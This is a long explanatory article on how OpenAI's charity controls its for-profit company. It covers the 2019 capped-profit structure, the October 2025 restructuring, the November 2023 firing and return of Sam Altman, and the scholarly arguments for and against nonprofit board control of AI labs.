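# Nonprofit board control of a for-profit AI lab

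## How a charity controls OpenAI: its powers in 2019 and since 2025

Under nonprofit control, a charity's board can appoint and remove the people who run a business, whatever share of its profits the charity owns. OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is the main example in artificial intelligence. It began as a charity in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and turned that subsidiary into a corporation with ordinary shares in October 2025. The charity has kept control throughout. Its board used that control most visibly in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The charity's powers are narrower now than they were then, and much of the debate about whether a charity can keep a commercial AI lab safe concerns that difference.

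The charity was the OpenAI nonprofit until the 2025 change and is now the OpenAI Foundation. The company it controls is now OpenAI Group.

### Whom the directors serve

A charity can earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to private individuals. Directors of a tax-exempt charity may not take a share of its earnings, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains in an account of OpenAI's restructuring. If a charity owns a business, investors in the business may share its profits, but they usually get no seat on the charity's board and no vote on its members. OpenAI's charity has no shareholders. Its registration papers (OpenAI, 2017) include the certificate, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, that set it up as a "non-stock corporation".

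A charity has no owners, so its directors owe their fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the charity and its mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outdoes people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity. Attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, enforce the duty on the public's behalf. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025), in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, describes the attorney general as the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

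OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company with a looser rule. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank these three. Under section 365, a director meets this duty by making any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

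Suppose a new model would earn a lot of money but pose some risk to the public. A charity's director may consider only whether releasing it serves the mission, while a PBC's director may also count the revenue as a reason to release it.

### From donations to investors

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a charity, it would have no shareholders pressing it to cut corners. The founders worried that Google would build AGI first. Altman wrote in a 2015 message that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quoted the message in an open letter to the two attorneys general.

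OpenAI's weak point as a nonprofit was funding. Backers committed $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By the coalition's count, donations came to $130.5 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. In March 2019, OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission (OpenAI, 2019). Altman told a conference that October that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019).

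OpenAI set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The charity was the general partner, the partner that manages the business, so its board governed the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, with money at stake but no control. They all signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including every decision to pay investors.

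Later documents were even more explicit. The April 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI affiliate, put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit and warned that the company might never make one. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company at the time, warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Anyone who had signed such terms would have struggled to sue over a decision that put safety ahead of returns.

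OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. It declares there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promises to spread AGI's benefits widely, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, to do the research that makes AGI safe, and to cooperate with other institutions. It also promises to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believes safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

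The most unusual promise is known as "stop and assist". If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so the text does not specify who decides whether a rival qualifies.

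### The profit cap

Under OpenAI's capped-profit rule, investors could earn only a set multiple of their money, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used when OpenAI announced the scheme. If that stake would otherwise have returned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

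The cap had no effect below $1 billion, and critics at the time wondered whether such a high limit made OpenAI any different from other start-ups. Its designers meant it for the case in which OpenAI built AGI. They expected that the company would then create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors, and they wanted the excess to belong to the charity.

OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, an online post that collects the public evidence, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits". The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase compounded, a cap would double in about four years, and if AGI took long enough to arrive, the cap would be too high to limit investors' returns in practice. OpenAI has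 never published the full terms, so outsiders cannot work out what the charity gave up when the caps ended in 2025.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested a total of $13.8 billion by the 2025 restructuring. In return, it gained the right to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, with one large exception. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested after the first round, so the 100-times limit on returns did not automatically apply to it.

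OpenAI licensed only "pre-AGI" technology. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained at OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's website from 2023: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and the other commercial terms, so on paper a few charity directors could cut off OpenAI's largest investor from what would be the company's most valuable technology.

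The board's power to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI may have been weaker than it looked. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. If the report is right, the board could not have ended Microsoft's rights just by judging that a system met the Charter's definition of AGI. The system would also have had to be capable of generating those profits.

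Under the October 2025 agreement, the board no longer had the final word on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. More important, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration could still make those rights non-exclusive and end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It could also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run to 2030.

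An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced six months later, on 27 April 2026, removed most of what remained. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue to 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that it was gone. They are probably right about all the commercially important terms, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have that one role. The charity can no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft by declaring that it exists.

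### What changed in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and the plan they allowed in October 2025 kept the charity in control, subject to conditions. The fullest public text of those conditions is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed; Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The ownership figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the comparison with the earlier arrangement draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

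| | 2019 structure | Structure since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The nonprofit's board governed the company itself | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time; other shareholders have a limited power of removal |
| Directors' duties | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Mission only on safety and security; the PBC balance on everything else |
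| Profit cap | 100 times for the first round, negotiated afterwards | None |
| Vetoes | Unnecessary, since the nonprofit managed the company | Foundation approval for six kinds of corporate change; committee approval on safety and security |
| Ownership | Nonprofit about 2%, according to a 2023 press report, plus all returns above the caps | Foundation 26%, Microsoft 27%, employees and other investors 47% |

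The charity did well financially, at least compared with its earlier shareholding. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The charity also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Ownership is a poor guide to control. Under the old structure, the charity owned perhaps 2% of OpenAI and ran everything. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" that arrangement to protect the charity's ultimate control. Some coverage has confused ownership with control. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control" because it kept only 26% of the shares. In 2025 the charity lost the right to manage the business, but it now chooses the people who do and can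 refuse certain decisions.

### Class N shares and the power to remove directors

The Foundation's control now rests on a special class of stock, the Class N shares. As long as the Foundation holds them, it has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Its written approval is also necessary before OpenAI Group can

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the statement of its mission;
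- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto.

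As Not For Private Gain reads OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These other shareholders held 74% of the company in October 2025. If votes follow ownership and only they vote, removing a director would take the holders of about 49% of the company. The coalition notes that the Foundation's 26% would make removal harder, which suggests that its shares count in the vote. In that case the others would need about 67%. Either way they would need Microsoft, because the rest of them together held only 47%.

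A determined group of investors could remove directors they thought too devoted to the mission, but they could not choose the replacements, because the Foundation fills every empty seat. The yearly limit on removals comes to two directors on a board of seven, the size of OpenAI Group's board after the restructuring.

The two boards have mostly the same members. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and annual training on the duties of each role for directors who serve on both boards. They also required that most of OpenAI Group's directors be independent of management, and let that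 board decide which directors are independent.

Under the conditions, OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

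OpenAI Group must also publish the Charter, including the stop-and-assist promise, as the principles by which it pursues the mission. The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain's lawyers think it would have to be to bind the company legally. Altman (2026) has since published a newer statement, *Our principles*, which according to Euronews (2026) emphasizes giving everyone access to AI and having society adapt to each new level of capability. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that in September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate of incorporation since the restructuring.

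### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors follow the PBC rule and may weigh profit against the mission. On safety and security issues, however, a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This restores something close to the 2019 duty for these decisions. The clause does not cover lobbying unless it counts as a safety matter. Not For Private Gain criticized this limit because a company's commercial interests can easily differ from the public's when it lobbies.

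The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) lets the Foundation take part directly in the same decisions. The committee dates from 2024, before the restructuring, and a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 sets out its authority to oversee the safety of OpenAI's model development and deployment. The attorneys general insisted that it remain a committee of the Foundation and not move to OpenAI Group. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

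This is the strongest operational power that the charity still has. The committee can stop one release and leave everything else running, whereas appointing directors changes a company slowly and firing them is a drastic response to a single model. The power clearly covers launches. It might also cover decisions to train a larger model or to deploy an unreleased one on the company's own systems, depending on what "safety and security" means in the consent and the contract, neither of which OpenAI had published by September 2026.

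## The case against: the firing of Sam Altman and what critics conclude

The OpenAI nonprofit's board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Critics of nonprofit control disagree about what went wrong. Some think a charity's directors will always be too weak to hold a commercial lab to its mission. Others think directors who answer to nobody are dangerous because they can hurt both investors and the mission.

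### From the firing to Altman's return

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders, the smallest possible majority of the six, voted to fire Altman.

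The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) reconstruct the firing from press reports in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he had been removed as chief executive and as a director. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had learned of the decision only moments before. OpenAI's public statement (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as Fortune reported that day.

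By Saturday, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman's team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, and so did OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This answer matched the terms investors had signed, but it did not persuade the staff.

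On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that firing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". In response, Microsoft announced it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and also Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

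The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and the news was public by the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it later gave up because of antitrust concerns. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

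### What the board lacked

Nobody overruled the directors, and the law firm that later reviewed the firing found that they had acted within their "broad discretion". They could have kept Altman out indefinitely, but OpenAI might have lost almost all of its staff.

The board depended on Microsoft for computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, recounts that Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The board was also vulnerable because employees expected to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the firing, those investors began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Skilled AI developers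 could also easily find other work, and Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI staff.

The directors also gave the public no example of what Altman had concealed. Nadella testified in 2026 that he could not get clear answers from them either, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the same trial that McCauley and other directors heard at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

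Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Even if he never made the demand, Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, which probably did more to bring Altman back than any demand could have. Microsoft had no right to choose OpenAI's directors, yet jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates for the new board.

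### Why the directors fired him

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

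WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without making a full inquiry, warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the firing to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

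OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. On the day they announced its results, the board gave Altman back his board seat and added three directors who had experience running large organisations.

The former directors have since given fuller accounts. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the aim of the firing had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission". Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over its turn towards profit. Toner testified that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance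 to oversight, and said the firing had no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been worried for about a year and called the firing a "Hail Mary". He said he then backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury there had been misunderstandings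 and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board".

Loss of trust was therefore a real motive, as WilmerHale and the directors agree, whether or not Altman deserved it. They differ more over safety. Early press reports treated safety as central and described a clash between Altman and Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised that of Anthropic, a rival lab. WilmerHale later ruled out product safety as a reason for the firing.

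The 2026 testimony fell in between. Murati said Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley said the directors doubted they had meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

These accounts can be reconciled. The directors may not have objected to any particular product, but may have feared having to judge the next, more dangerous one on the word of a chief executive they did not trust. In that case, candour mattered so much to them because of safety. This reading best fits the evidence, although most of that evidence comes from people with an interest in how others remember the firing.

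### Too weak: the argument from amoral drift

Two weeks after Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Advanced AI needs huge investments, and investors expect a return. Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Amoral drift is the tendency of a company with a social mission to slide towards ordinary profit-seeking under pressure from capital, staff and markets.

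The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term for companies listed on the stock market. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for such a company and plans to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Small shareholders each know that their own sale will not decide the outcome, so they take the money even if they would prefer the company to keep its commitments. The directors foresee this and drop the commitments first to avoid losing control.

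OpenAI's structure blocked that route, since no bidder could buy control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's founders had guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups are short of cash and banks rarely lend to them, so they pay employees and some suppliers partly in shares. These employees and suppliers want higher profits, as any investor does, but unlike ordinary investors they can cripple the company by withholding something it needs. The chapter calls such shareholders "superstakeholders". At OpenAI they were the researchers, who could leave, and Microsoft, which owned the computers. Ordinary employees might resist a risky strategy for fear of losing their jobs, but AI developers had little reason to worry about that.

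The chapter concludes that a different legal form, such as a public benefit corporation, would probably not have helped. It considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety targets, but safety is hard to measure and some harms may surface years after the shares have vested. A company could instead pay wages with money borrowed on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, but few investors would want to lend on those terms. Like Tallarita, the chapter ends by looking to government for a solution.

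Its account of November 2023 is, by its own description, partly guesswork. Employees had a lot of money at stake, but they also had other reasons to sign the letter. Murati backed Altman's return because she thought the company was at risk of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also supported it. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, she told the jury she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Sutskever voted to fire Altman despite holding a stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026. These few prominent witnesses may be unusual, and their examples don't show what most of the 700 were thinking, but the letter alone doesn't prove that employees sided with profit.

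This objection does not refute the claim that the board was weak, because a board that cannot function without its staff has to give way when nearly all of them threaten to leave, whatever their motives. There is also some evidence that OpenAI drifted afterwards. Campbell testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and that by the end of 2024 the company was disbanding her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control.

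### Too free: the argument from Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept that such boards may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They call directors or trustees "mission guardians" if investors did not choose them and they may put a mission above investors' returns. A company cannot reward guardians for results the way it can reward ordinary directors for higher profits, because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Investors also cannot replace guardians who do badly. The result may be what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they think the mission requires.

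The paper identifies only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged damaging to the brand.

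For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. Then in July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, whose company made and sold the ice cream in Israel and in the territories beyond its 1967 borders. The directors held that sales in the occupied territories conflicted with the company's values. Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live, so in Fried and Reiter's view leaving the territories meant leaving Israel altogether. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned it.

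At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to Zinger the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to stop sales there had helped give Zinger the right to sell the ice cream in perpetuity, when its licence had been due to expire at the end of that year.

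They sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independents resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

The harm to the mission, as the directors understood it, is clear, while the harm to investors is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the announcement and to the later departure of its chief executive. But Unilever had also published disappointing results that month, as rising commodity prices cut into its margins. News coverage linked the chief executive's exit to a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug maker GSK and to the arrival of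 an activist investor.

The paper finds the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the most safety-minded people there, eventually left to start rival companies. The paper concludes that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". That caution is appropriate, because both might have left anyway. The investors came close to losing everything, but they had accepted that risk when they invested, and OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply by February 2024.

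Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring left the danger in place, because the charity kept control. They recommend that investors insist on a way to remove guardians, as Anthropic's investors have. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs can do much for the public, because competitors will take up any profitable work those labs refuse. But they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's directors were easier to remove.

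Only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have had guardians whom investors could not remove. The paper acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for twenty years without an open breach. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The comparison is weaker still if safety was not among the OpenAI directors' motives, though the paper argues that the damage was the same regardless of motive.

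Both boards lost because someone else had more practical power. Unilever could hand over the Israeli business against the board's wishes, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. A stronger board might have got its way at Ben & Jerry's, at a higher cost to Unilever. The two criticisms are therefore less opposed than they look, because each board had enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it.

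### Bad design or bad execution

A defender of nonprofit control can reply that OpenAI's directors simply handled the firing badly. WilmerHale's findings support this. The directors could have investigated first, briefed Microsoft, prepared examples of the conduct they objected to, and chosen a successor who would support them. Murati, their first choice, signed the letter against them within three days.

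Some of these mistakes may have come from the board's design. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that a board with no shareholders and little contact with daily work could not predict how employees and Microsoft would react. That seems right about the three outside directors, but Sutskever worked at OpenAI and misjudged the reaction too. Secrecy also had a purpose, since advance notice would have given Altman's allies time to organise. Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if people with money at stake had appointed the directors. They may be right, but such directors might also have been slower to act on a real danger.

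Better preparation would have helped the board most with the staff, who might have been more divided if they had heard in November 2023 what Murati and Sutskever told a jury in 2026. It would have helped less with computing power, because the board would still have needed Microsoft's servers even with half the employees on its side.

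## The case for: an enforceable mission, the restructuring fight and the record since

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who coined the term "amoral drift", nevertheless wanted OpenAI's charity to stay in charge. In April 2025 both signed Not For Private Gain, an open letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI from ending nonprofit control. Other signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees. They did not claim that the board had worked well, and they asked the attorneys general to secure more independence, information and staff for it. They argued that if the charity gave up control, the public would lose something it could not get back.

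### What an ordinary company does not offer

The signers argued that the interests of OpenAI's investors will at some point conflict with those of humanity, and that whoever is in charge should then have a legal duty to put humanity first. A charity's directors have that duty. Investors cannot vote them out for fulfilling it, and an elected official can take them to court if they neglect it.

An ordinary company offers none of this. A public benefit corporation (PBC) offers little more, since only its shareholders, who have the strongest financial reasons to favour profit, can sue over the public benefit. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) noted that in the more than ten years since Delaware created the PBC, no reported case had shown anyone enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

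OpenAI's leaders used to make much the same argument. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the company's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its mission. He listed the charity's control, its directors' duties, the independent majority on its board, the profit caps and the charity's right to govern AGI. The signers asked why these safeguards had become obstacles by September 2024.

They also argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, and compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* offers the best counterargument, which is that OpenAI is only one company, and others could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. An independent charity with $150 billion to spend on lobbying for binding rules might therefore do more good than one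 that controls a single lab. That may be true, but the charity OpenAI proposed would work on health care, education and science instead.

Former employees took the argument to court in April 2025, when they asked for permission to file a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain cited the brief to argue that OpenAI had repeatedly benefited from being a charity, so it would be unfair to let it drop that structure under the pressure the structure was meant to resist.

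The nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz are more guarded in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. They warn that the business could put profit ahead of the charity's purpose if OpenAI did not follow the rules for charities, and conclude that "some government authority" must remain alert. On this view, the duty to put the charity's purpose first is effective only to the extent that officials enforce it.

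### OpenAI's plan and its reasons

OpenAI announced its plan on 27 December 2024. A new PBC would "run and control" the business, and the charity would become a minority shareholder with its own staff and programmes. Press reports in January 2025 put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two recent valuations was used.

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. In a court filing, it said its structure made it hard to attract investment and to hire and keep skilled people, because every significant competitor could offer conventional shares. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to withhold promised money, or to reclaim with interest what they had already paid, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. SoftBank,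 the Japanese investment group, still had $22.5 billion to pay in.

OpenAI also objected to the charity's control itself. It said the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, but could not put them ahead of it. The coalition suspected that the real aim was to remove this limit. It also saw no reason why simpler shares required the charity to give up control. Zingales thought a cap of 100 times the money invested was no real barrier to raising capital.

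The outcome supports the coalition on at least one point. In October 2025 the profit caps ended, the charity kept a weaker form of control, and SoftBank approved the rest of its investment. The most important investors evidently accepted a charity that appointed the directors. It is less clear whether they would have accepted the stronger control of 2019, since nobody made them choose.

### The reversal of May 2025

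Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. In California, pressure also came from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civic groups. Unlike Not For Private Gain, it mainly wanted an independent charity to hold the nonprofit's assets.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as a driving force behind California's investigation. The campaigns probably helped, but only the attorneys general could have sued on the public's behalf to stop the plan.

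The announcement left open the most important question, which was whether the charity could make the company put the mission ahead of profit. A PBC's directors, even if appointed by the charity, might decide that their duty to balance interests required them to favour profit. The charity could fire them, but as Not For Private Gain pointed out a week later, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The coalition therefore asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in everything. It also asked that the charity keep all its existing powers over the business, including the power to fire executives, or that OpenAI create an equally strong means of enforcement.

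In September 2025, while negotiations continued, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it. They could not have made that argument to a company that no charity controlled, though they could have relied on other laws.

### What the campaigners won and lost

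The attorneys general approved the restructuring on 28 October 2025, subject to 20 commitments from OpenAI. The table shows what happened to each of the six safeguards that Not For Private Gain had asked them to protect.

| Safeguard requested in April 2025 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The attorneys general can enforce that duty | Partly: they can enforce the Foundation's own duties and OpenAI's 20 commitments |
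| Profit caps stay | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes, but OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the charity | No |
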